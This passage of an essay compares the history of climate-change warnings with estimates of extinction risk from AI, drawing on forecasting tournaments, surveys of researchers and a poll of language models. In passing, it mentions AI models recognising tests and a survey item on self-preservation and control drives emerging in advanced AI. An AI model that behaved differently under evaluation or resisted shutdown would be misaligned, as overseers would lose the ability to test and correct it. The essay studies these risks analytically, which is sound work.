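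Hinton's point about the missing remedy can therefore support either ranking. If nobody knows how to control advanced AI, researchers should start looking early, because nobody knows how long the search will take. But a government that can fund only one project can be much surer of the result if it replaces a coal plant. Someone who accepts Fodor's low estimate for AI, and so ranks climate change first, could still want inspectors inside AI companies this year if inspections would reduce the risk now and might come too late in 2035.

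## Climate change was once speculative too

For most of the past 130 years, the case for global warming rested on calculations that many scientists doubted. People who worry about AI point to this history when critics call an AI catastrophe speculative. They argue that if everyone had waited for proof of harm from warming, the world would have lost decades in which it could act. The strength of the comparison depends on what climate scientists knew at each stage and on how many other predicted harms never occurred.

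### From a calculation to a measured cause

Around 1860 the physicist John Tyndall showed that carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb heat radiation. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. Nobody had observed such a warming. Arrhenius thought it would take 3,000 years of burning fossil fuels to double the concentration, according to *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008). At the present rise of about 2.5 parts per million a year, the concentration will reach twice the pre-industrial level in the late 2070s, less than two centuries after Arrhenius's paper.

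In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström published laboratory measurements suggesting that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would cause little warming. Most meteorologists accepted this for decades.

Guy Callendar, a British engineer, reopened the question of whether carbon dioxide warms the climate in 1938. He calculated from weather-station records that the world had warmed by about 0.005°C a year over the previous half century, and he attributed 0.003°C of that to carbon dioxide. Professional meteorologists distrusted both the readings and the explanation. Callendar thought the warming would be beneficial because it would help northern farmers and hold back the glaciers.

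In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass answered Ångström's objection. Using an early computer, he calculated the absorption layer by layer and found that extra carbon dioxide still traps heat high in the atmosphere, where the air is thin and dry. His calculation treated clouds and water vapour crudely, and it left open whether the gas would stay in the air. Many scientists expected the oceans to absorb almost all of what people emitted. In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess estimated from radioactive carbon that a molecule of carbon dioxide enters the sea within about ten years, but they also noticed that the chemistry of seawater limits how much extra gas the surface can hold. They still concluded that most of the carbon dioxide from fuel had gone into the ocean.

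From 1957 Charles Keeling measured carbon dioxide in Antarctica and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, far from local pollution, and by 1965 his measurements showed an unmistakable upward trend. That year, a panel advising President Lyndon Johnson wrote that burning the world's recoverable fossil fuels could triple the concentration, and that emissions by 2000 might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate.

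### A warning while the planet cooled

Temperature records did not yet support the panel. In 1963 J. Murray Mitchell had combined data from nearly 200 weather stations and found that the planet warmed until about 1940 and then began to cool. So when Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published their influential calculation in 1967, theory predicted warming despite the cooling in the latest observations. Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air but accounted for the extra water vapour that warm air holds.

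The main dispute then was about dust and smoke, which reflect sunlight. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as many of these particles could trigger an ice age. Critics soon showed that they had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. James Hansen and his colleagues tested the effect of particles by putting those from the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali into a climate model, which reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed. They concluded in 1978 that greenhouse gases had become the stronger influence.

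A year later, the meteorologist Jule Charney led a review for the US National Research Council. His panel estimated a range for the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would cause and called the possible damage real. In the foreword, Verner Suomi, who chaired the council's climate board, warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

| Year | Who made the estimate | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
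|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | 5 to 6°C |
| 1938 | Callendar | 2°C |
| 1956 | Plass | 3.6°C |
| 1967 | Manabe and Wetherald | About 2°C |
| 1979 | Charney's panel | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 1990 | IPCC, first assessment | 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth assessment | 2.5 to 4°C |

In June 1988 Hansen told the US Senate that he was 99 percent sure the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Many colleagues thought this premature. The IPCC was more cautious in its first assessment two years later. It estimated that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous century, accepted that natural variation might explain this, and did not expect unequivocal proof of a human cause for a decade or more. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, before that proof arrived.

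### How the early projections fared

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures observed afterwards, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten projections matched the observed trend within the margin of error, four were too warm and three were too cool.

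A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than its makers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming produced by a given amount of extra trapped heat:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in trapped heat,

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the extra heat trapped by a doubling of carbon dioxide. By this measure 14 of the 17 passed. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, for example, overestimated the warming by about 54 percent. But it also assumed that trapped heat would increase 27 percent faster than it did, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more of the gases then used in refrigerators. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an error of roughly a fifth, which is within the margin.

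The result is impressive, though a little less so than the count suggests. Three of the 17 projections are Hansen's scenarios for different levels of emissions, and they could not all come true. Several of the models from the 1970s also benefited from two mistakes that cancelled out. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their projections too hot, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too cool. In a summary for the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019), the team cautioned that climate sensitivity was still uncertain.

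Oil-company scientists did about as well. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found 16 projections from 1977 to 2003 in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of them, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research. Ten of the 16 matched later observations, or ten of 12 if each graph or table is counted only once, so the published accuracy is 63 to 83 percent. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade. Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

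Exxon's managers told the public something else. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral about Exxon's conduct, but anyone can check their main finding by comparing the old graphs with the temperature record.

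### The lesson for AI

Waiting for visible harm would have been a mistake, and to a large extent governments did wait. Fossil-fuel emissions have doubled since Charney's review. If they averaged 28 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year over those 47 years, then at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes they caused

28 × 47 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.6°C

of warming. No policy could have prevented all of it, but an early start would have prevented some. David Gee makes a similar complaint about hazards in general in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, which criticises scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept that something does harm.

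The fact that a catastrophe hasn't happened yet is a bad reason to dismiss the risk, and this lesson from climate change may apply with more force to AI. Warming harms people gradually, so late action still helps. After a permanent loss of control, nobody would be able to act on the evidence it provided. But the lesson gives no reason to think the AI scenario is likely.

The second lesson people draw is that an industry with money at stake will manufacture doubt. The futurist Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, argues that the incentives in AI are different. Oil companies played down the danger of their product, whereas some people who work on AI have a commercial interest in playing it up, since a technology that might end the world sounds powerful. That is a good reason to discount what AI companies say about their own importance. A commercial motive is a weaker explanation for the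 warnings from Hinton and Coxon, who gave up jobs at AI companies.

Exxon's record also does not show that everyone who doubts a warning is acting in bad faith. Ångström based his doubts on an experiment, and Plass improved the theory by answering it. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for their doubts about AI that anyone can examine, and comparing them to oil executives does not answer those reasons. Exxon's conduct was so damaging because its public statements did not match its private projections. An AI company would be guilty of the same thing if its internal tests showed much more danger than it admitted.

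### What AI has in place of carbon dioxide

By the end of the 1970s, climate scientists had measured a cause of climate change, understood how it worked and knew which quantity to forecast. AI researchers have partial counterparts to these.

| | Climate science in 1979 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured cause | Carbon dioxide in the air | Computing power used in training |
| Link from cause to effect | Absorption of heat, measured in laboratories | Scaling laws, observed in trained models |
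| Quantity to forecast | Average surface temperature | Error in predicting text, or length of tasks completed |
| Outside check | Cooling after the Agung eruption | Tests, which models may recognise as tests |
| Estimate of the final harm | None that scientists agreed on | None that researchers agree on |

AI's closest equivalent to a physical law is a scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a standard measure of a language model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used to train it. Ten times the computing power reduces the error by about 11 percent. The pattern held over a very wide range, and companies have planned their spending around it. But while Plass could start from the way molecules absorb radiation, researchers found the scaling law by fitting curves to results, so it can stop holding without anyone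 knowing why.

The larger difference is that Keeling's measurements and Manabe's model together produced a warming forecast that later temperature readings could disprove, while no present measurement could disprove Ord's 1 in 10 estimate in that way. A lower error in predicting text makes a system more capable, but nobody has a formula for converting capability into the chance that people lose control.

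Some of AI safety researchers' predictions have at least partly come true, such as that models would be able to recognise tests, and this is some evidence in their favour. However, a prediction without a number or a date is easy to count as a success, and nobody has gathered all such predictions and scored them as Hausfather's team scored temperature projections.

Some critics point out that climate scientists correctly forecast warming, while AI researchers have promised too much since the 1960s. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. This record is good evidence against trusting AI timetables that rest on confidence alone. It is weaker evidence about whether such machines are possible or dangerous, since Arrhenius was right that carbon dioxide would warm the planet even though he overestimated how long this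 would take by a factor of more than fifteen.

### The early warnings were about warming

Scientists in the 1960s and 1970s predicted higher temperatures, and Hausfather and colleagues tested temperature forecasts. The success of those forecasts is very weak evidence on whether warming could end humanity. Claims that a hotter planet could lead to failed states and a lasting collapse still rest mostly on judgement, as they did in 1979.

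Hansen's forecasts of gradual warming were far more reliable than his forecast of catastrophe, though both used the same physics. His 1988 projections captured the physics of warming well, but his 2009 warning of a runaway greenhouse effect was almost certainly wrong.

The history of climate science therefore supports forecasts that AI will grow more capable, which extend measured trends, more than it supports forecasts of what capable systems would do to people. It also does not help rank the two hazards, because neither has a record of successful forecasts about extinction.

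### Warnings that failed

People remember the climate warning partly because it came true. Suppose scientists issue 100 speculative warnings and 10 turn out right. If people remember all 10 of those but only 9 of the 90 wrong ones, they will think that more than half of such warnings come true, when only 10 percent do. Anyone who cites climate change to defend speculative warnings about AI needs to look at the warnings that turned out wrong too.

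The famine forecasts of the 1960s are the most instructive failure. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock predicted mass starvation within a decade. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did occur in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but they killed far fewer people.

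These forecasters based their warnings on a measured cause, the fast growth of the world's population, which has since risen from about 3.5 billion to 8.2 billion. They were wrong to infer that food would run short, because farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser. The world's grain harvest has more than tripled since the early 1960s. The warnings did little to bring this about, since India had imported the new wheat seed in 1966, before either book appeared. Forecasts of extinction from AI and from climate change also assume that people will fail to adapt.

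The other famous failure, a scientific consensus in the 1970s that an ice age was coming, is largely a myth. Politicians and columnists have often cited it as a reason to distrust later climate scientists. Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979 that bore on the climate of the coming decades. They classed 7 as pointing to cooling, 44 as pointing to warming and 20 as neutral. The cooling papers received only 12 percent of the citations. Other reviewers might class a few papers differently, but no reasonable reclassification would produce a consensus on cooling.

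The global cooling scare of the 1970s came mostly from the press. *Newsweek*'s much-quoted 1975 story, "The Cooling World", named four scientists, none of whom offered a forecast. A popular 1976 book warned that cooling could kill billions of people by 2050. Reid Bryson, a leading proponent of the idea that dust was cooling the planet, wrote in the book's preface that there were very few pages he could accept without questioning their accuracy or balance. Anyone who relied on headlines would have been badly misled, because more scientific papers predicted warming than cooling.

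### The 88 alleged false alarms

A few well-known cases can't show how often warnings turn out to be wrong. The most systematic attempt to find out appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The first volume, published in 2001, covered only warnings that people had ignored, such as those about asbestos. Its editors also looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

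Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, who studies environmental risk, not the Hansen who worked on Mount Agung.) They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four works on supposed scares. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent) that the risk did not exist.

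| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Accusation looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Global warming, which two books from the 1990s had dismissed as a scare, is among the 28 real risks.

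Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of false alarm, so their figure of four out of 88 shows that critics of regulation often make such accusations without good grounds. It does not mean that 95 percent of warnings are right, since it doesn't cover the many warnings that nobody acted on or wrote a book about. The list also includes no famine forecasts and omits the supposed ice age.

The count also depends on the definition. The Scientific Alliance objected, in a commentary published by Cambridge Network, that an alarm without regulation cannot count as false and that "high confidence" is the reviewers' own judgement. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The first objection matters here, because someone comparing AI with past warnings wants to know whether the danger was real, whether or not a government acted. The claim that the MMR vaccine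 causes autism was false, and it frightened parents into refusing the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were baseless and all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, the total would be

4 + 11 + 32 = 47,

or more than half. Both assumptions are extreme, but they show how wide a range the same 88 cases allow.

It is also hard to tell whether a warning was right once people have acted on it. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little failed on 1 January. Some people conclude that the work succeeded, and others that the danger was small. If companies slow down AI and no catastrophe follows, people will disagree in the same way about whether the slowdown prevented one.

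### A false alarm can be a reasonable decision

The swine flu case comes closest to the choice governments face over AI, because officials had to act on a fast and possibly enormous threat before an epidemic had begun. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. It resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. The epidemic never came, and some of the roughly 40 million people who were vaccinated died or fell seriously ill as a result of the injection.

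The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its price at any probability above

135 million / (0.5 × 3.9 billion) ≈ 7 percent.

This leaves out the harm the vaccine did and the value, beyond the economic cost, of the lives an epidemic would have taken. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously an overreaction. But one member of the expert committee had suggested the cheaper course of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea. Some experts later said officials had discussed it during a break and rejected it because they feared people would die while the doses were on their way.

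## Which experts to trust, and on what question

President Ford could not judge the flu strain himself, so he relied on experts, and most people are in the same position with AI and climate change. If they simply believe each field's specialists, AI looks like the greater extinction risk. Many AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at 5 percent or more, while climate scientists seldom put a number on extinction at all. But climate scientists have a much better forecasting record, and it would be odd to rank AI higher just because the field with the weaker record gives higher estimates.

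### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried to find out whether specialists and good general forecasters could agree about such risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts on many subjects. Participants made their forecasts alone, then argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. Experts and superforecasters started in separate teams and later joined mixed ones.

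The organisers paid participants for accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. For dates after 2030, they instead scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The table gives median forecasts. In the rows about a single hazard, the experts are specialists in that hazard. Extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000.

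| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause kills at least 10 percent within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups differ eightfold on how likely AI is to end humanity, but both put the extinction risk from AI at a little over five times that from nuclear war. Ord puts it at 100 times. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so their ranking of the two depends on whether the question is about extinction or a catastrophe of that size.

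The tournament cannot rank AI against climate change, because the organisers left climate change out of the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Experts had advised them that it would act too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within five years. A tenth of today's population is 820 million people, so that would mean 164 million deaths a year. Parncutt's billion deaths, spread over one or two centuries, would fall well short of that rate. The five-year limit suits wars and plagues, but a thirty-year famine could kill more people than either and still not count as a catastrophe.

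### Doubts about the numbers

The medians don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, converts 163 forecasts of extinction by AI into annual risks. For the period to 2100, the middle 90 percent of the non-zero forecasts range from about 1 in a million to 37 percent. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, gave a forecast of exactly zero.

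The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in effective altruism, a movement that Ord helped found. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts willing to spend months arguing about existential risk with people they didn't know were unusually open to strange ideas.

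The format of a question can affect the answer even more than the choice of people does. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were shown examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the public's estimates differed by a factor of 750,000, and even a thousandth of that would be a factor of 750.

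Participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. That skill might be a sign of better judgement, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

### The first results

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. One of these outcomes was an AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters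 had given a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups made the same kind of error about the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity. The experts thus expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth. Their better score on AI may be due as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of the subject.

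The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates deserved more trust, but it found no meaningful correlation between short-range accuracy and long-range estimates. The test was weak, though, because participants' scores differed little and individual forecasters on average did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The answers to the next large batch of questions will be known in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

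After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 if AI that could cheaply replace all human labour arrived by 2070. Their estimate rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent. The experts, of whom fewer than 25 answered, went from 2 to 6 percent. So if the superforecasters were wrong about the pace of AI, correcting the error would roughly quadruple their estimate, and the experts' estimate on the same assumption would still be six times as high.

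The institute later brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI and had them look for the source of their disagreement. The worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but barely converged. They expected that learning the answer to even the most informative question that could be settled by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

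The two sides agreed about more than those figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried side gave a 40 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and the death of half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about when the danger would come. A government that trusts the sceptics would expect to have more time, but it would still have little reason to think the problem imaginary.

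### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can reach thousands of specialists, compared with a few dozen in a tournament. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. *Extinction of the human species* reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome.

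For the main question, 1,321 of them estimated the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Because the question included disempowerment, the result is closer to Ord's existential risk than to extinction risk, and multiplying it by the world's population would overstate the expected deaths. Grace's group asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. A disaster with one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the wording alone, or chance, can apparently double the median.

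These answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind such numbers without asking for a probability of extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of conference papers, and received 111 responses (about 10 percent). Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship in AI safety.

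| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

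At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people overstate the risk. These views are consistent, but headlines about the share of experts who are worried tend to obscure the fact that some hold both.

Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63 percent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that Thorstad attacks. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence for this is thin. Knowledge of the term correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Respondents' views hardly changed after Field gave them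 a short passage to read, which for some was a warning about AI. And Thorstad remains unconvinced despite knowing the literature on instrumental convergence well.

Low response rates leave all such results open to bias. Suppose 30 percent of researchers are worried, and 20 percent of the worried ones answer a survey but only 10 percent of the rest do. Out of every 1,000 researchers, 60 worried and 70 unworried ones reply, so 46 percent of respondents are worried. Grace's group tried to limit this problem by sending invitations that revealed little about the questions, but no survey with a 10 or 15 percent response rate can rule it out.

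### Agreement among 241 language models

Anyone who doubts experts' estimates because they vary widely might seem to have more reason to trust estimates that agree. In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers Grace's main question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of human researchers answered between 0 and 70 percent.

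The models are not 241 witnesses. They learned from much of the same text, which includes the published surveys and probably Ord's estimate, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Statisticians can express the loss of information. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

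independent ones. With n = 241 and ρ = 0.5, the result is about 2. Even with ρ = 0.1 it is only about 10. Nobody can measure ρ here, because that would require knowing the true risk. A narrow spread doesn't help either, since 241 copies of a single model would agree even better.

Kauk draws the same conclusion about independence but notes a pattern that simple copying does not explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. They might understand the danger better, but they might also have absorbed more of what worried people have written, and newer models, which are also generally more capable, did not give higher estimates.

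The briefing material for the tournament listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5 percent. The experts' median of 3 percent may partly reflect that list. If so, their estimates are not independent, which is the same problem Aird saw in the earlier ones.

### What climate experts have been asked

Polls of climate scientists have mostly been about temperature and damage. In 2021 the journal Nature heard from 92 of the 233 IPCC authors it contacted. Six in ten expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, and 82 percent expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes. In 2024 The Guardian got replies from 380 of 843 IPCC lead authors and review editors, 77 percent of whom expected at least 2.5°C. The response rates, about 40 and 45 percent, are far higher than in the AI surveys. But the answers are not comparable with those in the AI surveys,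 since "catastrophic" in the Nature poll could mean a ruinous flood and the other answers are about temperature.

Survey results can depend heavily on which experts answer. In 1994 William Nordhaus published estimates by 19 specialists, including economists and natural scientists, of what warming would cost the world economy. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as large as those of the mainstream economists. Both groups considered the same amounts of warming, so they disagreed about how nature and society would respond. Natural scientists know more about what heat does to forests and fisheries, and economists know more about how people replace things they can no longer get.

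Nordhaus also asked how likely warming was to permanently cut world income by a quarter or more. That would be a disaster, but far less severe than extinction.

Superforecasters, rather than climate scientists, have directly estimated the risk of human extinction from climate change. *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change* explains that the Forethought Foundation commissioned the forecasts in 2022 to accompany MacAskill's book. Ten specialists commented on the first round, including Matthew Burgess, a critic of *Climate Endgame*. The forecasters' combined estimate was a 1 percent chance that climate change will be a cause of human extinction by 2100, and 3 percent by 2300.

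The 1 percent figure for climate change is probably due in large part to rounding and to one person who answered 10 percent. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) reports that all but one of the forecasts for 2100 were between 0 and 1 percent, and that the median of the more precise figures in that range was 0.00055 percent. The tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38 percent for AI, which is less than half of the 1 percent figure but about 700 times that median.

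The definition was also very broad. Climate change had to be a necessary cause of extinction but did not have to be sufficient, so a war over water that ended with an engineered plague would count. One forecaster estimated the chance of extinction from each of six other sources, then multiplied each by the share of cases in which climate change would be a precondition. These added up to 0.048 percent, about 1 in 2,000. A fifth of that total came from extinction by AI, so comparing the two hazards on this definition counts some of the same disasters under both.

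### What each expert knows

"The risk from AI" and "the risk from climate change" each cover several questions, and knowledge of the hazard itself is enough to answer only some of them. Much of the original puzzle comes from treating each risk as a single question that one profession can answer.

| Question | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| How large will the hazard become? | Climate scientists, with tested models | AI researchers, with measured trends |
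| Can people limit it? | Energy and policy researchers | Researchers in AI safety and computer security |
| What would it do to societies? | Specialists in farming, health, economics and conflict | Specialists in disease, weapons, infrastructure and government |
| Could everyone die, or the survivors fail to recover? | Nobody with a record | Nobody with a record |

Climate scientists earned their reputation on the question in the top row, and it does not make them experts on the one in the bottom row. Likewise, an AI researcher who can build a language model has no special knowledge of how hard it is to make a plague or seize an army. Some people therefore trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, since a struggle between people and machines would partly involve politics and war, which superforecasters know well. Others reply that the struggle would also depend on what the machines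 could do, and that the superforecasters underestimated those abilities more than the AI experts did.

People who worry about a danger are also more likely to study it, as Narayanan and Kapoor said of forecasters. In Field's survey, safety researchers disagreed strongly that people overstate the risks, while academics and industry engineers leaned slightly towards agreeing. That gap could reflect what safety researchers have learned or what they believed before they started. Selection can also make the staff of AI companies less worried, because those who come to fear the technology may quit, as Hinton and Coxon did. Climate science presumably attracts people who worry about the climate, but temperature measurements can correct a physicist's bias, while nothing yet corrects a bias about extinction in either field.

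In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasting contests are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback comes slowly and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Karger later told Rodriguez that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the experts and the superforecasters might both be wrong.

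### A fair comparison

A better study would put the same questions about both hazards to the same people. The tournament shows why this matters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, so part of each answer reflects how fragile a person thinks the world is. Take two invented experts:

| | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| A pessimist | 10% | 0.1% |
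| An optimist | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both think AI is 100 times as dangerous as climate change, but the pessimist's estimate of each risk is 100 times the optimist's. If the pessimist works on AI, the optimist works on the climate, and each estimates only the risk in their own field, AI appears 10,000 times as dangerous. If they swap jobs, the two risks appear equal. Having each person compare both risks removes this effect and gives the ratio needed for a ranking.

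The sample should include AI researchers and climate scientists, as well as people who study famine, epidemics, war and how societies recover from disasters, and forecasters who have no stake in any of these fields. The organisers would have to choose participants at random from defined lists and pay them enough that most answer. Everyone should answer alone, before any discussion and without seeing other people's estimates. Half could answer in percentages and half in odds, to test how much the format affects the answers.

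The questions should cover extinction, permanent collapse and the death of a tenth of humanity separately. They should extend well beyond 2100 and not require the deaths to occur within five years. They should also specify in advance how to count a disaster involving both AI and climate change, such as a war over failed harvests that AI systems make worse.

Surveys would be more useful if they asked experts for the probability of each step towards extinction as well as the total. An AI researcher and a climate scientist who disagree widely about the risk of extinction may agree about warming and about AI itself, but disagree about whether governments would share grain after three bad harvests or switch off a profitable AI system that had begun to misbehave. Historians and political scientists have evidence on how governments behaved in earlier famines and industrial accidents, but hardly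 any existing surveys have asked them.
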